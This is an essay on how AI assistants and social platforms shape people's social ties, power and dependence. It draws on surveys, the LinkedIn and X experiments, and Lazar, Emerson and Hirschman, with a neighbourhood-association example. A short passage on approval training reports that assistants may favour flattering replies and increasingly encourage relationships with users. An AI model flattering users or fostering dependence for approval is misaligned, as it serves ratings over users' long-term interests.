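# How AI assistants and platforms that mediate social ties affect users' autonomy and dependence

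## What it means for a system to mediate social ties

People have long kept up some relationships through third parties. Letters went through a post office, introductions through a relative, and a club's business through whoever held the address book. Online platforms and, more recently, AI assistants now do much of this work, and a few companies run most of both. Some people also treat an assistant as a companion. Psychologists, designers and political theorists disagree about whether users come to depend on systems they do not control, and whether the judgements and friendships they form through those systems remain their own.

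### Ties, intermediaries and operators

A social tie is a lasting relation between two people, such as friendship, kinship, acquaintance or shared membership. Nodding to the same neighbour for three years probably counts as a weak tie, but a chat with a stranger on a train does not count. A community is a group of people who are connected by many such ties and think of themselves as belonging together. Its members need not meet in person. According to Pew Research Center's *Community and connection online*, nearly four in ten US adults say they belong to an online community, although roughly half of Americans say that online relationships mean less than those formed in person.

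An intermediary is a system through which people find, reach or understand one another, together with the company or state body that runs it, called the operator. An app that condenses two hundred unread group messages into four lines is an intermediary even if a different app delivered the messages, because it shapes what a member believes the others said. Users mostly deal with the system and rarely with the operator, but the operator can change a ranking rule, a price or the underlying AI model overnight.

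In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Google DeepMind research scientist Iason Gabriel described an AI assistant as an agent that helps a user with a wide array of tasks in different domains and can carry out a long sequence of actions without the user stepping in. People also use the term more loosely for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, even when they only answer in text, and surveys rarely separate the two.

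A companion is an AI system that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not the operator sold it for that. Because the definition depends on use, the same product can be a study tool at one moment and a companion the next. One 15-year-old in Texas, quoted in KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), uses ChatGPT and Gemini to practise test questions. Before one of his first chemistry tests, he also used ChatGPT as a confidant, repeatedly asking it whether he would be OK.

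Under these definitions, a user's relationship with an AI companion is not a social tie, because it includes only one person. The definitions separate systems that connect someone to other people from systems that fill a place another person might have had, since the two are easily confused. They are not a judgment of the user's feelings.

### Four ways of mediating

An intermediary's simplest role is to deliver one person's words to another unchanged. Facebook does this for direct messages and group notices. Facebook and YouTube remain the two most widely used platforms in the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026).

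An intermediary may also choose who meets or sees whom. Platforms hold far more posts and profiles than anyone could look through, so a program ranks them and shows each user the top few. On TikTok, for example, viewers barely search because the app plays one clip after another, which determines whom they see next. Common Sense Media (2026), a child-advocacy nonprofit, found that more Americans aged 9 to 17 watched short videos of this kind daily than did any other activity it measured. Most of those clips come from strangers and lead to no tie. But operators use the same kind of ranking to order friends' posts, suggest contacts and propose dates, which affects which ties form and which ones people keep up.

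A third way is to speak for a user, by drafting a message, summarising what others wrote or proposing a reply. One common example is Grammarly, which corrects and rewrites text. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey from March 2026, found that 34% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used such a writing assistant, as had 55% of 16- and 17-year-olds. The question did not separate school essays from messages to friends, so the share who had used one to write to friends is presumably lower.

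Finally, a system can stand in for a person, so that someone who might have talked to a human talks to software instead. Snapchat's My AI, for example, is a chatbot inside an app that people otherwise use to message their friends. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among popular companion services, alongside Replika and Character.AI. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, mentions people who talk to AI "clones" of relatives who have died. A clone can also stand in for the user, in which case standing in for someone is hard to distinguish from speaking for them.

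*Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) explores the border between speaking for a user and standing in for them through interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn. The researchers showed participants eight imagined uses of a clone, defined as an AI system that draws on one person's data, responds as that person would and acts through the features of a social platform. Mood Modifier speaks for the user by rewriting their replies during a conversation to make them more polite or professional. Interactive Profile stands in for the user by holding conversations with their contacts in the user's manner. Undercover Rejection, which writes and delivers messages that turn down invitations, could count as either.

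One workable test is that software stands in for the user when it sends a message the user hasn't decided on. If I decide to skip a dinner and the software words my refusal kindly, my friend has still heard from me. But if the software declines because I usually decline, my friend has unknowingly dealt with a stand-in. A fourth concept, Clone Housekeeping, which likes and comments on friends' posts to keep the user active online, also counts as standing in, even though each act is tiny. These concepts were design sketches, not products on sale, but some of their features predate the study. For example, LinkedIn gave recruiters one-click personalised opening messages in May 2023.

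Most large intermediaries mediate in several of these ways. Facebook carries messages and also ranks posts, and a user can ask a general-purpose assistant to draft a note to a sister and also confide in it.

### Approval and memory

Developers build an assistant from a language model that has learned to predict text and has no particular tendency to be helpful or pleasant. They show people replies to a prompt and ask which they prefer, or collect ratings from users, and then adjust the model to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Assistants also receive other training, for example on tasks with checkable answers, but approval does much to shape their manner. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train for approval in brief, isolated interactions, while people use the resulting assistant for months. People may therefore prefer a flattering answer that doesn't serve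 them in the long run, and the ratings don't measure that later effect.

There is some evidence that assistants increasingly encourage relationships with users, as one would expect. Kirk and colleagues ran 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 100 test prompts and scored how far the replies encouraged a relationship with the user, for example through expressed personality, simulated emotion and personal investment. On a scale of 1 to 10, the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). However, another AI model, GPT-4.1, did the scoring from a rubric, and the trend does not show that approval was the cause, since an operator can decide to give its assistant a warmer character. Better evidence on approval comes from the same team's month-long trial, in which people's early ratings overstated how engaging they would later find a warm model.

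A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next. To make it appear to remember, the operator stores past conversations, or notes on them, and adds the relevant parts to the text the model processes before it answers. The assistant can then ask how a job interview went or return to a family quarrel the user described last week. This makes replies more useful and makes the exchange feel continuous, as a friendship does. It also gives the operator a record of the user's relationships, including what the user said about other people who never agreed to this. Young users seem to have a rough idea that what they type does not stay private to the chat. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 71% of the 9- to 17-year-olds correctly thought that chatbots might use it for training.

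It is unclear how much memory adds to an assistant's appeal. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a model with or without access to their earlier chats, and detected no difference in how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. But participants had only four weeks of short daily sessions, so I would not extend that result to someone with two years of stored conversations.

### How common the practice is

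Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, a sample of UK adults matched to the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use was on general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (68%), while only 5% used AI designed for companionship. Studying or regulating companion apps alone would miss most of it. Younger people were more likely to use AI in these ways, and heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others.

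American figures for adults are lower. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026. Its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the figure for adults under 30 at one in five. Much of the gap from the British third is probably due to wording, because "social interaction" includes a lot of idle chat that most people wouldn't call support.

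The newest survey of teenagers, the Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (November 2026), covers 1,003 Americans aged 13 to 17 who use chatbots. Of these, 51% use them daily, and 46% say it feels like talking to a human. Among daily users, 58% say so, compared with 34% of the rest. Either frequent use makes a chatbot seem more human or teenagers who find it human use it more often, and the institute says it cannot tell which from its data.

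The 51% is closer than it looks to the results of the latest national sample of all young people, for which Common Sense Media surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 in April and May. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of teenagers in that survey had used a chatbot or companion in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 16% did so daily, according to Portfolio's *Már a 11 évesek több mint fele kipróbálta az AI-t* (2026). The 51% counts only chatbot users, while the survey figures count all teenagers and leave out schoolwork, which is a large part of what teenagers do with these systems.

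Frequency of use is a poor measure of companionship. Common Sense Media's March survey offers more direct evidence. It found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI system (about 32% of all the children surveyed), and 40% of users had practised conversations or social skills. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure for teenagers. In autumn 2025, 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. The Common Sense figure may be higher because "personal problems" is a broad phrase and the survey counted many kinds of AI besides chatbots. How common such use is remains uncertain, but the upward trend is clearer. A RAND Corporation study reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought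 help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that a higher share of students, nearly three in five, used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. But its 5,500 students attend schools enrolled in the foundation's mental-health programmes, so they are not a nationally representative sample.

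Trying a chatbot also doesn't mean relying on it. In the March survey, 56% of children said they would go first to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among those who often feel lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. OpenAI's first report on teenage use, covered in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), gives an average of under 15 minutes a day, with less than 2% of teenagers using it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures come from the company itself, and the average hides the heavy users, who matter most here. Still, the typical young user in 2026 has people to talk to and mostly talks to them.

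### Main channels

An intermediary is a main channel for a person or group if most of their ties would lapse, or become much harder to keep, without it. The test is to imagine that the system and all its stored data vanished tomorrow. A tie could more easily survive if the two people know who the other is outside the system and have a phone number, an address or a place where they run into each other. Two sisters who message daily on one app would soon phone each other, but two members of a hobby forum who know each other only by screen names might never find each other again, however warm their friendship was.

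How much a system mediates someone's social ties is different from how much they would miss it. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 32% of teenagers named YouTube as the one platform they couldn't live without and that only 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT. Teenagers presumably value YouTube mostly for the videos, and a teenager could lose it and keep every friend. Conversely, people may feel no attachment to a scheduling tool even if their whole group keeps in touch through it.

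The later arguments use an invented example of a neighbourhood association with 40 members. Its secretary kept the member list in a notebook until she moved away, and the association then handed the work to a company's AI assistant. The assistant keeps the list, introduces newcomers, drafts messages and arranges meetings. Nobody is attached to it, and everyone agrees that the association runs better than before.

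The assistant carries the association's notices. It speaks for members when it drafts both a complaint about parking and the reply. It also influences who meets whom. The association's 40 people make 780 possible pairs (40 × 39 / 2), and nobody knows all of their neighbours. When a forty-first person moves in, there are 40 possible introductions, and if the assistant proposes three, those become more likely to happen than the other 37. The assistant does not yet stand in for anyone, but it would if it began answering newcomers' questions in the chair's name without the chair seeing them.

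If the service disappeared tonight, neighbours who share a landing would go on talking, but a pair whom the assistant introduced last month, and who know little more than each other's first names, might well drift apart. The association would be worse off than most of the friendships in it, because no member has the full list needed to call the other 39 together. Someone would have to spend a few weekends knocking on doors, and that would be only the first task the group would face if it left the service. If the treasurer had kept a printed copy of the list with phone numbers, the same assistant doing the same work would be a convenience rather than a main channel.

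## The power of an intermediary over the ties it carries

An operator that runs a group's main channel has some power over the group's ties, even if it never considers using it. The company behind the association's assistant could change how the assistant chooses whom to introduce, or stop it from adding newcomers to the list, and the members would have to accept the change or rebuild the list themselves. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) analyses this kind of power and asks when anyone could rightly hold it.

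### Power from outside and from within

Lazar defines power, roughly, as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. States mostly exercise what he calls extrinsic power. They lay out streets, pass laws and punish breaches, and people deal with each other directly within those limits. A law against loud parties after midnight leaves neighbours free to choose whom they invite and what they talk about, and they can still break it and risk a fine.

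If two people know each other only through an app, they can do nothing to or for one another that the app doesn't allow, so whoever designs the app partly designs their relationship. Lazar gives the example of Horizons, Meta's virtual world, where users move around as animated figures. To stop users from groping each other's figures, Meta put a boundary around each figure that others cannot cross, instead of banning the behavior and punishing offenders.

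Matchmakers and brokers held intermediary power long before computers. A matchmaker can adapt to each couple but only has time for a few. Marriage law and language shape far more relations, but nobody can change them at will or tailor them to one couple. According to Lazar, algorithmic intermediaries are new because they combine that reach with the matchmaker's ability to adapt. He cites Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's News Feed so that politically polarising posts would spread less. The change needed no cooperation from users and, unlike most shifts in social norms, had an identifiable author.

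The same design choices also affect what users can do to each other. Lazar suspects that many, perhaps most, of the problems people blame on platforms come from other users whom the platform lets contact them. He doesn't want to abolish intermediary power, partly because somebody has to limit harassment in a system that connects millions of strangers, and the operator is often the only party able to do it. People also gain too much from these systems to give them up.

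### What would justify it

Lazar still thinks such power needs a justification, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some above others and takes control of shared rules away from the people who live under them. He does not rely on the stricter view that merely being subject to such power makes a person unfree. He thinks the justification depends on what the power is for, how the operator exercises it and who has the right to hold it, so good results alone are not enough.

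If the assistant's introductions were excellent and made the neighbourhood noticeably friendlier, that would answer the question of purpose. Lazar would also care how the power is used. He would want members to know the rules and help write them, and the operator to apply them consistently and answer for its mistakes. He would also want members to have some way to resist if all this fails. He thinks the right to govern a community has to come from that community, through democratic procedures, and this limits who may hold the power. He grants that the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, often seems to rule reasonably and has impeccable procedures, but he denies that it has authority to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally.

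This standard is demanding for a company, which can't imprison people as a state can. Lazar accepts that the stakes are lower than with a state, but says they depend on how much of life the power reaches and how few people control it, as well as the worst it can do. Intermediaries are deeply involved in friendship and romance, which liberal states mostly stay out of, and a single chief executive may control an intermediary.

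Another objection is that dissatisfied users can leave. Lazar replies that staying implies consent only if there is a reasonable alternative, and that a badly governed rival is not one. Even where leaving is easy, he says, a take-it-or-leave-it offer gives users no share in making the rules. Requiring such a share seems right for a platform with a billion users but excessive for 40 neighbours choosing between scheduling tools, who could get most of what Lazar wants by voting on their own rule for introductions. His view that standards should rise with the stakes allows for a weaker requirement in their case.

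In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Jørgensen (2023) comments on an earlier version of the lecture. She agrees that operators govern their users, but would start from the rights of the governed rather than the authority of the ruler. One advantage of her approach is that it also covers injustice that no ruler causes. If each member of the association prefers to befriend newcomers of their own age, an elderly newcomer may end up alone even though nobody decided that she should.

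Jørgensen also thinks Lazar exaggerates the difference between algorithms and law. She distinguishes "formally social" options, such as marrying or holding credit, which exist only because a practice defines them, from generic options, which people can exercise in many ways. Whoever controls the practice can make a formally social option unavailable without forbidding anything. She says, for example, that American women could not have credit in their own name until 1974. Speech is generic and much harder to control, online or off. In 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters got past online filters by posting walls of text that repeated the characters for "good" and "yes".

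Lazar (2024) acknowledges that states also govern by removing options, and calls the contrast one of degree. Jørgensen's distinction still helps show how complete an operator's control is. Membership of the association's list is formally social, so the operator can end it by deleting a line. Conversation between neighbours is generic, and the operator can only make it more or less likely. Jørgensen concludes that people have a right not only to be governed well but also to influence the rules of the systems they live in, an idea she takes from work on physical cities.

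### The operator's levers

An operator can influence ties by choosing whom it introduces, what it shows each user, how it words messages, whom it admits or removes, and what it records. Researchers have run randomised experiments on the first three.

The largest experiments concern introductions. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature suggests new contacts to members of the professional network. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments from 2015 and 2019 in which LinkedIn randomly assigned over 20 million members to different versions of the feature. Some versions led members to form more weak ties, meaning connections to people with whom they had little contact or few acquaintances in common. One of the paper's measures of tie strength was M / (A + B − M − 2), where M is the number of mutual connections and A and B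 are the two members' total connections. This is the share of their combined connections, excluding each other, that they have in common. Two members with 100 and 60 connections, 10 of them mutual, would score 10/148, or about 0.07.

During the experiments, members formed about 2 billion new connections. The groups were alike on average, but their members formed different numbers of ties and a different mix of weak and strong ones, depending on the version they got. The mix also affected their careers. A new connection was most likely to precede a move to the contact's employer when the pair had about ten mutual connections. Even then, the chance was well under one percent per connection. The researchers counted a move when a member joined a company where the contact already worked, at least a year after the two had connected. Such a move doesn't prove that the contact helped.

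A LinkedIn connection takes two clicks, and many probably never become lasting ties. The study is therefore better evidence that an operator can change who gets the chance to form a lasting tie than that it can change who forms one. It also shows that operators influence these chances in the ordinary course of business. According to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*, LinkedIn's engineers were already adjusting the algorithm before the researchers realised the data could test a theory about jobs. Nothing in the study suggests that LinkedIn made these adjustments at its members' expense.

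*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of work published in *Science* in 2025, provides the best evidence here on what users see. It reports an experiment on X in which American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts in their feeds for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that contained at least four. After three normal days, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others for a week. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed, and 1,256 people finished the study.

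Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards people of the other party, from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their controls (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The team compares each shift to three or more years of change in American partisan feeling, although both intervals nearly reach zero. About 74% of participants said the extension did not affect their experience of X. Neither change significantly affected how often people reposted or liked posts, or how long they stayed, so an operator that watched only those measures might not notice that it had changed how users felt about the other party.

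It is unclear how long such effects last. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported the opposite, but neither difference was detectable in a survey the day after the experiment ended. The change in warmth did appear in that survey, but the team did not follow it further. Other changes to feeds have had less effect. Piccardi and colleagues note that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election found no evidence that a chronological feed affected polarisation. The X experiment also measured feelings about millions of strangers. It did not measure friendships, although a feed full of hostile posts might well sour a friendship across party lines.

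In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied wording and also asked participants about each other. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text message for about seven minutes. They randomly assigned whether each person could use short replies suggested by Google's software, and neither person knew which of the other's messages were suggestions. Suggested replies made up about one message in seven.

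People rated their partner as more cooperative and felt closer to them when the partner used more suggested replies. The estimated gains were 15.7 points for cooperation and 21.8 for closeness, but these compare a partner who used no suggested replies with one who used only suggested replies, so the difference in a typical conversation was far smaller. Participants who suspected their partner of using suggested replies judged the partner as less cooperative and more domineering, whether or not the suspicion was right. This is a correlation, and participants may have suspected partners they already found cold. They were also poor at guessing, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use.

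In a second experiment with 291 pairs, the team varied the tone of the suggestions. Conversations were about a third of a standard deviation more negative when the suggestions were negative than when they were positive. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the analysis. The suggestions therefore changed the tone because people sent them, and there was little sign that they changed what people wrote themselves. The participants were strangers in a single short chat, and people who have known each other for decades may be much harder to influence.

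According to *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and human connection, people trust a message less if they believe AI helped to write it, especially when the subject is emotional. They seem to mind the sender's lack of effort more than the use of AI. A platform operator that labels AI-assisted messages could therefore change how friends judge each other, even if it leaves the text of their messages alone.

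None of these experiments removed anyone, but the effect of removal is easier to predict. If two people can reach each other only through one system, its operator can end their contact by closing either account. It can also stop them from setting up another way to stay in touch. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) notes that eBay detects and blocks users' attempts to share contact details through its site. This protects eBay's position, but the example comes from commerce, where an operator that takes a cut of each sale has a clear reason to keep buyers and sellers from dealing directly. Academic experiments cannot show whether operators treat friendships the same way.

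Finally, an operator can choose what to record. Lazar observes that an intermediary can in principle log everything that passes through it. Encryption can hide message content from the operator, but whether to use it is also a design decision. Records let the operator use its other powers more precisely. For example, an assistant that stores who answered whom, and how quickly, can predict which introductions will succeed. The records also help the operator influence particular people. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to be more harmful than today's advertising, because advertisers mostly work from statistical patterns across large groups.

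### Does the intermediary only carry out users' choices?

An operator might say that it has no real power over ties because its users make all the decisions. They don't have to accept a suggested contact or send a suggested reply. In the association, a newcomer can ignore all three introductions and knock on any door she chooses, so on this view the assistant only saves her some time.

This objection is partly right. The suggested replies changed the tone of a conversation only when people sent them, and LinkedIn could not make anyone connect. The objection is mostly right when an intermediary delivers a message unchanged between two people who already know each other.

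Users' choices don't fully explain which ties form through a platform's introductions. One way to test this is to hold people's wishes fixed and change only the operator's rule. If the same ties form anyway, users' choices explain them. Randomly assigning users to different rules does almost exactly this, and on LinkedIn it led to different ties. Users had to consent to each new tie, but their consent didn't determine which ties they were offered.

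The assistant has 9,880 ways to choose three of the 40 members for a newcomer to meet. She probably has no view on most of these combinations, since she hasn't met anyone yet. The operator can influence whom she meets through a rule that seems harmless, such as favouring members who are likely to reply. If the same six people are always the quickest to answer, then after ten newcomers and 30 introductions, each of the six will have met five newcomers on average, and the other 34 members none. Under a rule that favours the nearest flats, newcomers would mostly know people on their own staircase. In both cases everyone has agreed to every introduction, but the rule has still changed who knows whom in the association. Under the first rule, the six might also have an advantage in the next election for chair.

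The operator could reply that the members asked for good introductions and the assistant supplied them, but members may disagree about which introductions are good. The newcomer would like to meet the retired plumber, but the plumber is tired of meeting newcomers. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between several. An assistant that acted only for the newcomer could fairly claim to carry out her choices, but one that arranges introductions for everybody has to weigh her wishes against the plumber's, and their instructions don't determine how. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer each user to have their own representative, but they accept that these representatives would still need a matchmaking service.

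The old secretary's notebook raised the same problem. She must have had favourites, and she may have steered newcomers towards them. But members knew that she was choosing and could complain to her at the next meeting, and her habits affected only one association. The assistant's operator can change the rule in an afternoon for every group it serves, and the members may never learn that there was a rule. If members wrote their own rule, such as taking turns down the list, the assistant would come much closer to carrying out their choices, though they would still need some way to check that it was following the list.

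## Dependence, and why groups find it hard to leave

The operator of the service the association uses can change how newcomers meet their neighbours because the members would struggle to manage without the service. The operator's power depends on how much the members need the service and what else they could use.

### Need and the lack of alternatives

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to ranking people as powerful or weak in general. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so he treated power as a property of a relationship. By his definition, A's dependence on B rises with A's investment in goals that B helps A reach, and falls as those goals become easier to reach without B. The effort or expense of an alternative also counts, so a rival service that takes months to set up reduces dependence only a little. He thought the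 exact formula should be determined by measurement.

He then set B's power over A equal to A's dependence on B. He defined power as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, so it shows only when B asks for something A would rather refuse. An operator that has never raised its price may therefore have as much power as one that has just doubled it. The power also extends beyond the matter that gave rise to it. Emerson's example is someone who needs another person's love and follows them into crime. Similarly, members who need an assistant for its list might accept new terms that let the operator read their messages.

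Emerson thought that other people could band together to limit what a powerful party may demand. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish his car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. Dependence therefore gives an operator power only to the extent that nobody else restrains it. People need their water company more than almost anything, but it can't order them about because regulators restrain it.

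### Use, habit and mutual need

Frequent use is weak evidence of dependence. Someone who watches an hour of videos a day may have five other apps that would do as well, but a member who opens their association's assistant once a year to find out when the annual meeting is may have no other way of knowing.

Habit is different from dependence. A person who checks an app whenever the lift is slow would feel odd for a week if the app disappeared, but might lose nothing they value. Habits can still lead to dependence if people let the alternatives lapse. For example, once everyone has stopped writing down phone numbers, they need the system that stores those numbers.

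Friends also depend on each other, and usually nobody minds. In Emerson's terms, each has power over the other, and neither has an advantage. He didn't think this cancelled the power out, since two people who need each other badly can both do a lot of damage. But each has a reason to be careful. The association and its operator depend on each other much less equally. If the operator serves 100,000 groups and this one left, the operator would lose 0.001% of its customers, while the group would lose its list.

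This gap can widen without any change in the association. Emerson imagined two children who are each other's only playmate. When a third child moves in and befriends one of them, that child needs the other less and gradually gets their way more often. Similarly, an operator that signs up another thousand groups needs each existing group less and can get its way with them more often.

### Four ways to reduce dependence

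Each party's dependence has two parts, investment and alternatives, so there are four ways to restore the balance. The association could value what the assistant provides less, perhaps by giving up organised introductions. It could also find other ways to get it, of which a printed list is the cheapest. It could make the operator value the association more, which Emerson called giving status. A famous customer can do this, but 40 neighbours probably can't. Or it could leave the operator with fewer alternatives by joining with other groups, so that the operator has to deal with them together instead of replacing them one at a time. Emerson compared this to workers forming a union.

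Emerson distinguished all four from cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that the demands are no longer painful to meet. Members who disliked the assistant's choice of introductions might come to see it as the normal way to meet people. They would be happier but just as exposed to the next demand, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that they are independent.

### Leaving and complaining

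If a service gets worse, its users can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and argued that each affects how well the other works.

When a group can't easily leave a platform, its complaints carry less weight, because much of their force comes from the threat of leaving. An operator that knows the association would need several weekends to rebuild its list can answer a complaint politely and do nothing. Members may realise this and stop complaining.

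But easy exit can also weaken complaint. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about quality, and would have complained the most, had switched to lorries, and the state-backed railway could operate without their money. If the association's six most active members could easily move to a better app, the other 34 might be left with a worse service and nobody to argue for improving it. People who can't leave have more reason to complain and to keep complaining.

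Their success depends on whether anyone has to listen. The old secretary had to face members at the next meeting, where they could vote her out, so staying and arguing was worthwhile even for those who had nowhere else to go. A company with 100,000 customers doesn't hold such meetings. Difficulty in leaving is most likely to strengthen complaints where members can vote or act together, and where the body they complain to can't easily ignore them.

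### Why nobody wants to move first

Leaving a service can be hard even when a better one is available and free. The reason is the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more of the people they want to reach use it.

Suppose an association has 40 members, each of whom can reach the other 39 on its current channel. Each contact is worth 1 to a member on that channel and would be worth 1.2 on a new one. Each member now gets 39, and would get 39 × 1.2 = 46.8 if everyone moved. But a member who moves alone reaches nobody and gets 0.

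Now suppose that k of the other 39 members have already moved, and that moving costs c in time and trouble. A member who stays gets 39 − k. A member who moves gets 1.2k − c. Moving is better when

1.2k − c > 39 − k, or k > (39 + c) / 2.2.

If moving costs nothing, a member gains by moving once at least 18 others have moved, because k must exceed 17.7. If moving costs 5, staying and moving are equally good when 20 others have moved, and a member gains by moving once at least 21 have.

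| Others who have moved | Value of staying | Value of moving, no cost | Value of moving, cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 0 | −5 |
| 10 | 29 | 12 | 7 |
| 17 | 22 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| 18 | 21 | 21.6 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 19 | 24 | 19 |
| 21 | 18 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| 39 | 0 | 46.8 | 41.8 |

Below the threshold, each member does best by staying, even though all 40 agree that the new channel is better. Above it, the rest have a reason to follow. Even a successful move leaves members worse off partway through. With no switching cost, when 18 have moved, each of them has 17 contacts on the new channel, worth 20.4, and each of the 22 who stayed has 21. Everyone is well below the 39 they started with. The movers exceed 39 only when 34 people have moved, since 33 × 1.2 = 39.6.

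A much better channel would help a group leave, but only to a limited extent. If each contact were worth twice as much on the new channel, a member of a group of forty would still need 14 others to switch first. A meeting would help more, because forty neighbours can agree to switch together on the first of the month, so nobody has to go first. Millions of strangers on a platform have no such meeting.

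The example assumes that members value all their contacts equally, which is rarely true. Someone who cares about only three friends would gain by moving once two of them had moved, because 2 × 1.2 is more than the 1 she would give up. Small circles can therefore leave a large platform quite easily. Leaving is hardest for people with many scattered ties and for anyone who has to reach everybody, such as the chair.

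### Paying for everyone to leave

Everyone in the association would like to be on the other channel. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025) looked for a stranger situation, in which people use a service but would prefer that nobody did.

The team recruited American college students online in the summer of 2023. The main samples included 371 active users of TikTok and 235 of Instagram, along with some non-users. Students first said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had also offered the other participating students at their university money to deactivate. The averages fell to $39 and $37, as one would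 expect from network effects.

The last question was about deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including their own. Here TikTok users would pay $24 on average to make it happen, and Instagram users $6. Some 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus. (The figures of $59 and $28 for TikTok, which Donaldson (2026) quotes in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, match an earlier draft.)

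The students' answers could affect whether they were paid. A computer would draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept it. Under this rule, a student gains nothing by exaggerating.

The two TikTok averages are consistent if being left out hurts. A user who needs $55 to leave alone, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave, is $79 worse off as the only one without TikTok than on a campus without it. For Instagram the difference is $53. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could make a service grow even if people don't like it. Each new user makes those who haven't joined more anxious about missing out, until joining is less unpleasant than staying out. Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without it, 76% gave fear of missing out as a reason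 for using it. Among the equivalent TikTok users, 40% gave this reason and a third mentioned addiction.

This trap would be harder to escape than the association's. Once all 40 neighbours have moved, none wants to go back to an empty channel. But the students still wanted $39 to give up TikTok when their peers had been asked to leave too. If the whole campus agreed to quit, many would be tempted to return, so the agreement would need some enforcement. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do.

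There are several reasons to be careful with these valuations. Only 57% of active TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. The mass deactivation also never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up and no university reached that target. The team admits that its instructions may have come close to deception. Students on average put the chance of reaching the target for Instagram at 45%, but even if it were reached, any one student was unlikely to be the person whose choice decided for everyone, so a careless answer was unlikely to matter.

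The results also depend on how the question is asked. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, although 60% put a negative value on it. For Instagram, more users said they would prefer a world without the platform than put a negative value on it. The median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to accept a campus-wide deactivation, so the average value of −$6 reflects strong dislike among some users rather than a typical view. A general dislike of technology companies doesn't fully explain the results, since students who answered the same questions about map apps put a clearly positive value on them.

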